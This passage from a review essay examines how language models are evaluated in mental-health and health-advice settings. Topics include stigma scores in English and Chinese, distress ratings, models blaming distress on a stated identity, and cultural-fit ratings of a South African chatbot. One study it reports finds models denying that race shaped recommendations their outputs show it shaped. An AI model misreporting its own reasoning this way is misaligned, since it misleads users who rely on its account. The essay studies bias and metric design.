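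The researchers also reversed the task by naming a symptom and asking the model which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. In English, the answers fitted the clinical pattern in 4 of 40 combinations. In 31, the model favoured the same nationality for both kinds of symptom. The prompt did not allow "neither" as an answer, and a forced choice can create an apparent preference, as Khan and colleagues showed with their questions about whose life to save.

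### A pattern that a stereotype would match

A model could get the highest possible alignment, 100 points, by choosing tiredness for every Asian persona and depressed mood for every Western one. Parker's patients differed by only 47 points, and 40 per cent of the Malaysian Chinese patients did not present with somatic symptoms. Because the measure does not penalise exaggeration, a model that stereotyped every persona would score higher than one that matched the patients accurately.

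The clinical pattern is also less consistent than the summary implies. Parker found that Australian patients reported depressed mood more often than Chinese patients, but Dere, Sun and colleagues found it more often among Chinese patients than among Canadians of European descent (*Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, 2013). Parker's Chinese patients also reported more suicidal thoughts, which count as psychological in the test. The evidence for India covers the symptoms psychiatrists emphasise, not those patients report.

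In *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion*, Chinese participants describing an episode of illness used twice as many emotion words as somatic words. Those who identified more strongly with Chinese culture used more emotion words, whereas the hypothesis would predict fewer. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the world into East and West is too simple, and that the difference partly depends on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires.

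They nevertheless suggest that chatbots could emphasise somatic symptoms for users from Eastern countries. A chatbot that did this would be relying on nationality when it could simply ask, "How has this affected your body and your mood?" The test would be fairer if it compared the spread of a model's 100 answers with the spread among patients, so that about 60 somatic answers for a Malaysian Chinese persona would score better than 100. Even then, it would measure what the model knows about a population rather than whether it understands what one person has written.

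### The same text in English and Chinese

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the same material in two languages. They began with six psychological instruments that measure stigma, asking each question 100 times in each language. One instrument gives two scores. The table shows the average scores, and higher numbers mean more stigma.

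| What the instrument measures | Scale | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people think of former mental patients | 1–7 | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Own view of people with mental illness | 1–7 | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| Reactions to people described in short vignettes | 1–5 | 2.61 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| What most people think of depression | 1–6 | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
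| Own view of depression | 1–6 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| Shame about seeking help | 1–5 | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Attitudes as a health professional | 1–5 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |

Scores were higher in Chinese in 13 of the 14 comparisons. Some of the increase may describe Chinese society accurately, since two of the measures ask what most people think, and Xu and Hu cite research that finds more stigma in East Asian settings. The other measures are harder to interpret because a model can't see a therapist or feel inadequate for doing so.

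The smallest differences are also less certain than their reported significance suggests. GPT-4o's gap of 0.05 on the second measure could be significant only if the calculation treated all 100 repetitions of each question as separate evidence. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the repetitions added little information. When they allowed more variation, the gap reversed.

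They then tested the models on two practical tasks. In one, the models had to detect stigma in interviews about Avery, a fictional person with depression. One participant, for example, would be on guard against a "possible violent outburst". GPT-4o detected 46.6 per cent of the stigmatising interviews in English and 42.8 per cent in Chinese. Qwen3's rate fell further, from 54.7 to 44.1 per cent, although its stigma scores had shifted less than GPT-4o's on most measures. With only two models, this is little evidence that stigma in a model's questionnaire answers causes it to overlook stigma elsewhere.

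In the other task, the models rated social media posts for depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. The figures are percentages of posts.

| Rating | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.6 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 41.7 |
| Too high | 36.9 | 35.0 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Too low | 18.5 | 21.7 | 12.4 | 15.4 |

Both models overstated severity more often than they understated it in both languages. Switching to Chinese led them to understate the severity of about three more posts per hundred. The increase was small overall but largest for moderate and severe posts, where a low rating could do the most harm.

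The Chinese posts were machine translations, and the correct ratings were for the English originals. If the translation softened a post, a Chinese psychiatrist might have rated it lower too. With the original translation, GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 only in English. With Google's translation, those figures were 24 and 15, so the choice of translator may explain part of the imbalance. Qwen3's imbalance was about as large with either translation.

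Xu and Hu chose Chinese partly because models have been trained on so much of it, which makes lack of ability a less likely explanation. Ability matters more in other languages. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026), models judged which of two simulated patients' dialogues showed more severe depression, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o mini scored 95 per cent in English and 92 in Bengali, but a small Llama model's score fell from 84 to 45.

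### Community members, outsiders and models

In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) used 1,198 posts, in their original words, from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers, and asked members of the writers' communities to rate them. All 321 raters were English-speaking adults in the United States, so these communities are cultures only in the broad sense that the American Psychiatric Association gives the word.

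Insiders belonged to the group in question and knew which forum a post came from, while outsiders were not members and saw only the post. At least four insiders and four outsiders rated the distress in each post as none, mild, or moderate and above. The researchers then combined the insiders' ratings of each post into one label and the outsiders' ratings into another, using a statistical method that gives less weight to inconsistent raters.

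Insiders and outsiders differed only slightly on whether a post showed any distress, and each group saw some in 77 per cent of its ratings. Individual insiders matched the insiders' combined label 82.3 per cent of the time, and individual outsiders matched it 80.5 per cent of the time. On the three levels of severity, the two groups' combined labels agreed for 63 per cent of posts, with a kappa of 0.44. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably ordinary variation between people, since insiders also disagreed considerably among themselves.

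Differences were larger in 240 posts that the researchers picked at random, without first searching for signs of distress. The odds of seeing distress in fathers' posts were about seven times as high for other fathers as for outsiders, with a plausible range of 2 to 22. Outsiders thought 86 per cent of the veterans' posts they judged distressed were asking for support, while veterans thought 63 per cent were. The design can't separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effect of knowing where the post appeared.

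Insiders saw more distress than outsiders in some posts and less in others. One veteran insisted he wasn't in a crisis, then described going to sleep with his hands tightly clenched. Insiders put the post in the top category, while outsiders called it mild. Another veteran vividly described being distressed by fireworks. Outsiders put that post in the top category, but insiders, who knew how common the reaction was, called it mild.

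The table compares the outsiders' and models' labels with the insiders' labels. The models received no information about the community, and the three open models are the versions that reason before answering.

| Rater | Too high (%) | Too low (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 18 | 19 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.2 | 14.9 |
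| Ministral-3-8B | 33.4 | 7.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.5 | 3.8 |

GPT-5's totals look almost identical to the outsiders', but its individual ratings tended towards the middle of the scale. It reported distress in about half of the posts where insiders saw none, and underrated 39 per cent of those that insiders placed in the top category. The open models overstated severity more than outsiders did, while Claude Opus 4 mostly understated it. No single correction would therefore work for all the models, and newer ones could err in either direction.

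On the 210 posts where outsiders saw more distress than insiders, the open models also overstated it 64 to 89 per cent of the time. On the 231 posts where outsiders saw less, the models understated it only 13 to 41 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the models rate distress as outsiders do, because a model that gave high ratings to nearly every post would produce the same pattern.

Four of the six models in the table matched the community's labels better than a typical member did. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the three levels, GPT-5 reached 0.615 and the median insider 0.567. Ministral scored just below that, at 0.559, and Olmo well below, at 0.478. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers scored each insider against a label that left out that insider's own rating, which made the label less reliable.

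Aquilina and colleagues also told the open models which community a post came from and showed them examples that its members had rated. This reduced overstatement but increased understatement, which rose from 8 to 17 per cent on the women's forum. In one post, a veteran felt guilty about an expected disability rating and mentioned "icky thoughts" about self-harm. Qwen3 rated the post in the top category without context but as "none" with the examples, and its stated reason was that the community treats guilt about benefits as routine.

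The insiders had called that post mild, so both of Qwen3's answers counted as errors. But the researchers' own instructions put any thoughts of self-harm in the top category, so Qwen3's original answer was safer and arguably correct. Community members are a good authority on what their expressions mean, but their average rating is not enough to decide who needs urgent help.

### Which errors the tests would catch

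If a model gave the man in Harare tips on making decisions, only the method of Aquilina and colleagues would have much chance of showing that the model had translated his words literally. Even then, Shona speakers would have to rate his message, and the mistake would show up only if it changed the model's severity rating. Sakai and colleagues use symptoms already described in clinical terms. Xu and Hu use Chinese posts translated from English, so the posts contain translated English expressions instead of Chinese idioms.

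None of the three studies directly tests for forced mapping to a diagnosis, and two of them build it into the task. Sakai and colleagues begin by stating that the person has depression, and Xu and Hu ask how severe the depression is. Aquilina and colleagues ask about distress, so their test would detect a model that treated every mention of thinking too much as serious. A model that rated the man's distress correctly but gave him the wrong diagnosis would still pass.

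Missed urgency is easier to detect. Xu and Hu's severity scale rates passive thoughts of self-harm as moderate and plans or clear intent as severe. Aquilina and colleagues put both in their top category, along with anxiety that disturbs sleep. They would notice if a model rated a suicidal man as mildly distressed, but not if it mistook his plan for anxiety that disturbs sleep. Sakai and colleagues can't test for this error because they give the model no message to read, but suicidal thoughts are nearly absent from the chosen symptoms, which is a warning sign. They suggest that safety training may suppress the topic.

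To catch all three errors, researchers could collect messages that Shona speakers wrote themselves, have other speakers explain what each writer meant, and have clinicians who know the language judge the urgency. They would also need to score whole replies, because scoring only a severity label would give a model no credit for asking the man what he is thinking about, which might be the rent, a death in the family or a plan to kill himself.

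## Experiments on whether models explain people by their group

A model can understand a message and still give the wrong reason for the writer's trouble. Kleinman and Benson describe clinicians who made this mistake when they blamed a bus driver's missed appointments on Mexican ideas about illness. Researchers can look for the same mistake in language models with a counterfactual test, in which they add a sentence about the writer's identity to a message that doesn't mention it. They then count unsupported attributions, which are answers that blame the writer's distress on that identity.

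Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind on ChatGPT 5.3 in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*. They took 50 questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups that people had sent to a counselling site. They submitted each question three times unchanged, three times with an opening statement such as "I identify as straight", and three times with one such as "I am a lesbian".

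ChatGPT mentioned the writer's sexual or gender identity for 39 of the 50 questions when the writer was LGBTQIA+, but for only two when the writer was straight. For nine questions, all in the LGBTQIA+ version, it focused on identity when the question gave no reason to. A gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh got an answer about past rejection and using humour as a social shield, although he had mentioned neither. Callihoo and colleagues counted a question if any of its three answers showed this behaviour, so the nine questions could represent between 9 and 27 of the 150 answers (6 to 18 per cent).

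### One sentence added to an unchanged message

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on three sets of social media posts: 654 Reddit posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, 500 posts about self-harm from another collection, and 153 Reddit posts about loneliness or lack of love that showed no suicidal risk. The researchers left out any post that already mentioned the writer's sexuality, gender identity, race, religion, disability or immigration status.

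They then put one sentence stating an identity before each post, such as "I'm an immigrant." Nine of the identities were marginalised (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled and immigrant) and four were majority identities (straight, cisgender, White and Christian). "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher" served as controls, and the post without an added sentence was the sixteenth condition. Six models answered every version under two system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. One was a request for a helpful and empathetic answer, and the other was a protocol the team had developed with a clinician. This produced about 250,000 answers.

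Under the plain prompt, each model's rates of recognising suicide risk and of pointing to a crisis service differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The differences between models were far larger. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about half of its answers, and Gemini-3.8-Flash did so in at least 96 per cent.

A patient's identity can still change models' other recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different social labels and the same clinical facts. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other patients. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases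 and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

To measure attribution, Goel and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, check whether each answer presumed or suggested that the identity was a cause of the distress:

Attribution rate = answers that blame the distress on the identity / all answers

Gemini did this in 4.6 per cent of its answers to the suicidal posts when the added identity was marginalised, compared with 0.5 per cent when it was a majority one. On the self-harm posts, the rates were 8.7 and 0.3 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same rates as Gemini. The other four models made few such attributions, and Phi-4-mini made almost none.

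The next table gives percentages of answers, pooled across all six models. A "resource" is a service for people with that identity, such as a helpline for trans people.

| Added identity | Attribution, suicidal posts | Attribution, self-harm posts | Attribution, loneliness posts | Resource, suicidal posts | Resource, self-harm posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
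| Trans | 3.5 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 19.0 | 27.5 |
| Black | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 11.6 |
| Gay | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 18.9 | 26.6 |
| Disabled | 1.4 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Latino | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Muslim | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Immigrants had the highest attribution rates in all three sets. Gemini attributed their distress to being an immigrant in 14 per cent of its answers to the suicidal posts and 34 per cent of its answers to the self-harm posts. Yet across the six models, fewer than 3 per cent of answers to immigrants in those two sets offered a resource for immigrants. Part of this gap may exist because no helpline for immigrants is as well known as the Trevor Project and Trans Lifeline, two prominent American helplines.

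Models made these attributions more often in answers to the loneliness posts than to the suicidal ones. An answer to someone in crisis is mostly safety advice, which probably leaves less room for explaining why the person feels bad. If so, the rate of attribution in everyday conversations about low mood may be higher than the headline figures.

The judge's labels are reliable when it flags an attribution, but less certain when it passes an answer. One of the researchers checked 50 labels, confirming 24 of the 25 attributions the judge had flagged and finding none in 25 answers it had passed. With so few passed answers checked, the judge could still be missing attributions in as many as one in nine of the answers it passes, and the true rates would then be well above those in the table.

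The judge also flagged 1.7 per cent of Gemini's answers to suicidal posts with no added identity, perhaps because the posts mentioned other things about the writer. Gemini's 4.6 per cent therefore probably includes some noise. Its result on the self-harm posts is more reliable, because the pooled rate for those posts was close to zero when no identity was added.

### When the stated cause disappears

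One post in the study came from a writer who was recovering from surgery, depressed, and worried about the rent and a relationship. The same model answered both versions of the post, and the table shows, in paraphrase, how it described the writer's troubles.

| Added sentence | Troubles named in the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm White." | The surgery, depression, money worries and the relationship |
| "I'm an immigrant." | The surgery, depression, immigration status and the relationship |

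The second answer leaves out the rent. The writer had not mentioned any problem with immigration status, and an immigrant may well be a citizen. The mistake could also affect the practical help that follows, because someone who can't pay the rent needs different advice from someone whose visa is in doubt.

In another pair, the model described the writer's state as deep distress when the writer was cisgender, and as severe depression and gender dysphoria when the writer was trans. Human therapists make similar assumptions. In *I'm Not Here to Teach You How to Be Gay*, a study of couple therapy, transgender clients report that therapists overemphasise gender dysphoria as a diagnosis, which negatively affects therapy. In *Microaggressions towards lesbian and transgender women*, therapists assessing a case rated subtly demeaning questions as more relevant when the client was not straight and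 cisgender.

Goel and colleagues call the models' behaviour "compassionate othering", a term from Bauer, Wienke and Führer's *Compassionate Othering* (2024). Othering means treating people as fundamentally different because of their group. It is usually associated with hostility, but Bauer and colleagues showed that it can also come with sympathy. They asked 124 German medical students to finish a story about a 22-year-old man who visits a family doctor with abdominal pain. In one version he had fled to Germany a year earlier, and the other version gave no further details about him.

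When the medical students in the stories decided that the pain was psychosomatic, they attributed it to stress at work, school or university if the man was not described as a refugee. If he was, they always attributed it to his flight or his life as a refugee. They were twice as likely to be warm towards the refugee, but only about half of the refugee patients received a diagnosis, compared with more than 80 per cent of the others.

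When a story opens with one striking fact, the writer is likely to use it, so some of this difference may come from the exercise itself. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that giving the other patient a neutral attribute, such as a hobby, might have made a better comparison. The student and teacher conditions in the chatbot study provide this kind of comparison, and the models rarely treated either occupation as the cause of the distress.

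People who score answers for empathy can also miss the mistake when the wording is sympathetic. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) divides expressed empathy into emotional reactions, interpretations of what the person is going through, and explorations of what they have not said. Suppose a rater gives one point for each of these when scoring the following three hypothetical replies to the writer who is worried about the rent.

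| Reply | Reaction | Interpretation | Exploration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. What worries you most about the rent?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "I'm so sorry. The stress of your immigration status must be exhausting." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "I'm so sorry. The stress of your immigration status must be exhausting. What worries you most?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The unsupported interpretation scores as high as the good question, and adding it to a question raises the score. Training a model to maximise this score could therefore make the problem worse. To avoid this, raters could give the point only if they find support for the interpretation in the person's message. Goel and colleagues did not score empathy, so they have only suggested that this effect is possible.

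Their own risk rubric, whose 29 items cover risks including bias and stigma, seems to have missed many of the attributions. On the self-harm posts, the judge found at least one risk in 14 per cent of Gemini's answers to marginalised writers and 11 per cent of those to majority writers. If every attribution had counted as a risk, the gap would probably have been seven or eight percentage points instead of three.

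### One picture of a whole group

A model that explains people by their group may also have a narrow picture of the group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. They told the models to speak from the perspective of a person with one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. The questions covered political issues and life with that identity. They collected 100 answers per identity from each model, and people with the same identities answered the same questions.

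On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Many of the models' answers about being non-binary described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Non-binary people gave more varied accounts, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

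Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of a group they did not belong to. For the question about life in America, they used six measures to compare each model's answers with those of the outsiders and those of the group's members. For people with impaired vision, the models resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked for such a person's view of immigration, GPT-4 said that they could not fully see the crowds at the border. It explained the person's politics by their eyesight, much as the immigrant's stress was explained by their status.

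The researchers blame the lack of variety on training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would answer yes to a question and 40 per cent no, and a model says yes with probability *q*. Its average penalty in training, known as the cross-entropy loss, is:

Loss = −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

The loss is smallest when *q* is 0.6, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the disagreement in the group. The later training that teaches models to behave as assistants is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest it for the two GPT models. Making GPT-4's choice of words more random did not solve the problem, because its text turned into gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's.

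These experiments tested role play by old models, so they don't show how a current chatbot advises a blind user. They do suggest a risk in using models to play patients, as CCBENCH-Health does, because a model that relies on a stereotype of immigrants will tend to produce much the same immigrant patient each time.

### Stereotype or personalisation

A chatbot that ignored everything people said about themselves would also serve them badly. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied when using such information becomes stereotyping. They sent seven models about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods, rather than health. In some, the user gave no sign of their race. In others, the user stated it outright ("keep in mind, I am Black") or hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group,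 such as a charity that mainly serves Black communities.

The researchers used official statistics to find what share of residents in each recommended place were of the user's race, then averaged these shares. They asked each model afterwards whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

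| Model | No sign of race | Race revealed, model denied its influence | Race revealed, model admitted its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The models' recommendations shifted towards places with more Black residents even when the models denied that race had played a part. Most of the denials came after a hint about race rather than an open statement of it. Researchers therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it stereotypes people, and have to compare its answers with and without the identity.

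Kantharuban and colleagues argue that users who openly state their identity may be asking for tailored advice, whereas those who only hint at it usually aren't. But treating everyone alike favours White users, who got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, because the default already suited them. Black, Hispanic and Asian users had to say more about themselves to get advice that fitted them equally well. The researchers want models to take identity into account only when the user wishes it, and to tell the user when they do.

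One objection to the way Goel and colleagues count attributions is that people usually mention what they consider relevant, so someone who opens a message about their distress with "I'm an immigrant" may be offering a clue. The controls partly answer this objection by showing that the models did not treat every opening sentence as a clue to the cause. "I'm a student" is just as unprompted, and studying is an obvious source of stress, but the six models attributed the distress to being a student in no more than 0.5 per cent of answers.

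The attribution may still be true. Discrimination does contribute to distress in marginalised groups, and a writer might be relieved that a chatbot had recognised it without being told. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this. Their measure shows only whether the message supports an explanation. They also could not ask the writers how they felt about the answers, because the identities were invented.

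Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, showed autistic people similar answers. They gave six models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised turning down social invitations 74 per cent of the time when the user mentioned being autistic and 16 per cent of the time when the user did not. The other five models shifted in the same direction.

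The researchers then showed examples to 11 autistic adults in the United States, who disagreed about them. One appreciated the caution because she did not want to be pushed into burnout. Another was furious at advice not to ask someone out. Several called the models' understanding of autism shallow or stereotyped, yet most said they would mention their autism if they asked a chatbot for this kind of advice.

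The interviews also suggest that a sympathetic explanation makes group-based advice easier to accept. After seeing only the statistics, many participants assumed the models were being condescending, but they viewed the advice more favorably once they read the reasons for it. That is worrying if the reasons are also assumptions about the group. The interviews covered only 11 people, who reacted to selected examples, so they cannot show how often users would object to advice about their own lives.

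### Reducing attribution without ignoring identity

The clinician-designed protocol reduced the attribution rate for marginalised identities across the six models from 1.9 to 0.3 per cent on the suicidal posts and from 3.6 to 0.8 per cent on the self-harm posts. With the protocol, the models provided crisis resources in at least 93 per cent of answers, and the share of answers with a risk on the rubric fell to between 1 and 5 per cent.

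The protocol never mentions identity. It tells the model to judge how serious the situation is and, in a crisis, to write fewer than about 150 words, follow a fixed series of steps and give no general advice. Such an answer has little room to explain the distress, rightly or wrongly. The models also engaged less with identity overall. Someone worried about the rent loses nothing by this, but a trans person who would rather call a trans helpline may no longer be told about one.

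A low attribution rate alone therefore does not show that a model handles identity well. A model that never mentioned identity would score zero, for the same reason that generic answers did well on CCBENCH-Health's avoid rate. Failing to mention identity can also be a slight. *I'm Not Here to Teach You How to Be Gay* counts denying a person's experience of marginalisation as a form of othering, and notes that slights are more likely when people pretend not to notice differences.

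Goel and colleagues recommend that models distinguish between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it matters and asserting that it explains the distress. Often it would be enough for a model to ask whether the identity matters instead of assuming that it does. For the writer worried about rent, a model could respond to that worry and then ask whether anything else was adding to the strain.

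To test for this, researchers would need posts in which the writer connects identity and distress, which the study deliberately excluded. One version could begin "I'm an immigrant" and then discuss the rent, while another could add that the writer's visa is about to expire. A good answer would address the visa in the second version and explain the distress in the first without referring to immigration status.

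The results may also differ outside the United States. All the posts were in English, and the researchers sorted the identities into majority and marginalised by American standards. In Pakistan, for example, "I'm Christian" would mark the writer as part of a minority, while "I'm Muslim" would not. A model might then attribute the Christian's distress to religion, or it might still apply American assumptions and miss a writer's plain statement that religion was the problem.

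## Expert ratings of health advice adapted to a culture

A model can avoid attributing people's behavior to their group and still give advice that suits only one kind of household. It might tell a parent who is worried about a child's weight to buy whole-grain bread, even though the family eats rice at every meal. To judge whether a model's output fits a culture, researchers have often asked professionals, usually doctors or psychologists, to rate it.

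### One item for cultural fit

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, reduced the judgement to a pass or a fail. They asked seven models six questions about a ten-year-old's risk of obesity, three times each, without mentioning the child's background. Two paediatricians, both co-authors, marked the 126 answers on five items, including Cultural Fit, without knowing which model had written each answer.

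An answer passes this item if its recommendations are "culturally inclusive" and it "does not exclusively recommend Western dietary frameworks", such as the Mediterranean diet. The paper says an answer can pass by doing any one of three things: acknowledging that diets or lifestyles differ, offering recommendations that people can adapt to their culture, or saying that advice should suit the patient's culture.

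The table gives pass rates as percentages, and the average total for all five items.

| Model | Accuracy | Cultural Fit | Total out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 89 | 72 | 3.00 |
| Qwen-3.5 Plus | 89 | 6 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.1 | 56 | 39 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100 | 0 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 0 | 2.06 |
| Gemini 3 | 61 | 0 | 1.67 |
| GLM-4.7 | 44 | 0 | 1.44 |

The paediatricians agreed on Cultural Fit for all 126 answers, a kappa of 1, but disagreed about accuracy six times. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect agreement to how easily a rater can find the relevant words in an answer, which is also the item's weakness. Suppose a model recommends whole-grain bread, grilled fish and salad, then adds, "Adapt these ideas to your family's food traditions." The last sentence is enough to pass, although a family that eats rice and lentils would not learn what to change.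 Detailed advice on cooking rice and lentils for an overweight child would earn the same single point. A developer could raise a model's score from 0 to 100 per cent by adding that sentence to every reply.

The failures are hard to interpret too. Only one of the six questions was mainly about diet, and a parent who writes in English without mentioning their background gives the model little to adapt its advice to. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Claude would fail to give culturally appropriate dietary advice in more than a quarter of encounters, and that four other models would fail every time. The item can't support either figure, because it doesn't measure whether a family could use the advice.

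Cultural fit can also make up for medical errors in the total score. GPT-5.3 met the accuracy standard every time and Grok only 56 per cent of the time, yet Grok has the higher total. Without the Cultural Fit item, GPT-5.3 would lead 2.11 to 2.00.

### Rewriting therapy around Ubuntu

Culturally adapted systems need a more demanding test, because their developers say the output suits a particular community. In *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) describe Karabo, a South African chatbot they based on Ubuntu. This southern African philosophy defines people through their relationships with others and is often summarised as "I am because we are".

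Karabo uses two techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment for depression and anxiety that helps people change how they think and act. Behavioural activation encourages people to return to rewarding activities, and cognitive restructuring helps them question distressing thoughts. In the Ubuntu version, someone might take part in a community event instead of exercising alone. A person questioning a thought would consider the evidence for it and also how their family might see the situation.

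The researchers had no large collection of African therapy conversations to train on. They started with Cactus, a set of about 31,000 artificial CBT sessions, kept those that used the two techniques, and cut them into 5,711 single exchanges. An older OpenAI model then rewrote the counsellor's side in five steps:

1. It added Ubuntu ideas.
2. It simplified the English.
3. It replaced words such as "depression" with everyday or bodily descriptions, such as feeling tired.
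4. It added Bible verses.
5. It added African proverbs from a list of 100.

The last two steps were partly random. For scripture, the model decided whether a verse would help, and a program then added one in about 70 per cent of those cases. For proverbs, the program drew one at random and asked the model whether it was suitable. If it wasn't, the program drew again, up to three more times. The team used the finished data to fine-tune GPT-4o mini.

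The client's side of the conversations did not change. Karabo was therefore trained on conversations in which a supposedly African counsellor answered clients from an artificial data set with Western origins. Forane and colleagues acknowledge that the model's representation of Ubuntu also came from mostly Western text.

It is unclear which ideas the model added. The paper's main account of Ubuntu consists of connectedness, competency and consciousness, but its description of the rewriting step lists control, commitment and challenge, which it attributes to therapy and resilience models. If the second list went into the prompt, the "Ubuntu" step may have added ideas from those models rather than from Ubuntu.

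### Seven criteria and Bernal's framework

For Karabo's own replies, the researchers set seven criteria of cultural expression:

- simple language
- familiar names and respectful titles
- culturally meaningful metaphors
- spiritual references that suit the context
- no stigmatising clinical terms
- familiar bodily descriptions of distress
- conversation that works towards a therapeutic goal.

Some of these come from the ecological validity framework, which Guillermo Bernal and colleagues published in 1995 for adapting psychological treatments to Hispanic clients. Its premise is that a treatment should fit the world its clients live in. The framework has eight dimensions, shown here with the nearest feature of Karabo.

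| Dimension | What a designer considers | Nearest feature of Karabo |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Expressions that clients use and understand | Simple English |
| Persons | Whether clients share a background with those who treat them | A familiar South African name |
| Metaphors | Sayings and symbols that the group shares | African proverbs |
| Content | Knowledge of the group's values and customs | Bible verses |
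| Concepts | How the treatment explains the problem | Distress as a matter of relationships |
| Goals | Whether client and treatment want the same outcome | Relief of symptoms |
| Methods | How clients receive the treatment | A chat window modelled on WhatsApp |
| Context | Social and historical circumstances | Avoiding diagnostic words because of stigma |

A designer can use the framework to find what may need changing, but not to determine whether a particular change is right. Other teams have consulted the intended users about their changes. Forane and colleagues cite a team that adapted a digital mental health programme for young Chinese adults by holding focus groups with potential users and changing the characters, stories and illustrations. No prospective users took part in the work on Karabo.

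The paper gives no scores for the seven criteria and does not identify who applied them. It illustrates some of them with quotations from nine test conversations and acknowledges that titles and metaphors were not prominent. Karabo's replies in those conversations contain no African proverbs, despite the training.

### Why the psychologists marked scripture down

Three South African psychologists, each with at least ten years' experience, rated random samples of the rewritten training exchanges, comparing them with the originals. The table shows their average ratings out of 5.

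| Change to the counsellor's words | Rating |
|---|---|
| Ubuntu ideas, simpler English and no clinical terms | 3.82 |
| Bible verses | 2.36 |
| African proverbs | 3.86 |

The first rating covers three changes at once, so nobody can tell what the psychologists thought of the Ubuntu ideas alone. None of the ratings applies to the finished chatbot, although the abstract says that psychologists rigorously reviewed the model itself.

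A psychologist explained the low rating for scripture by saying that they would "generally not incorporate religious comments within psychological practice". Forane and colleagues conclude that future versions should let users choose whether to receive religious guidance, because users differ in religion. They also conclude that the psychologists were following the secular norms of Western practice, and that the low rating therefore confirms the need for spiritual adaptation.

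The second conclusion may be partly right, since secular training could lead psychologists to undervalue something their clients want. But the researchers also treat the high ratings for Ubuntu and proverbs as confirmation of their approach, so no rating could have counted against that approach. Despite the low rating, Karabo's instructions still told it to assume, where appropriate, that the user was Christian.

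The test conversations show more about this assumption than the ratings do. One user says that praying used to calm them but that God no longer seems to hear. Karabo misses this plain cultural cue and never mentions prayer or faith in its replies. Another user is afraid of being cast out by their family and would like to try music. This user says nothing about religion, but Karabo guesses that they are religious and ends with a verse about trusting in the Lord. It would have been better to ask each user whether faith mattered to them.

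### Whom Ubuntu and scripture represent

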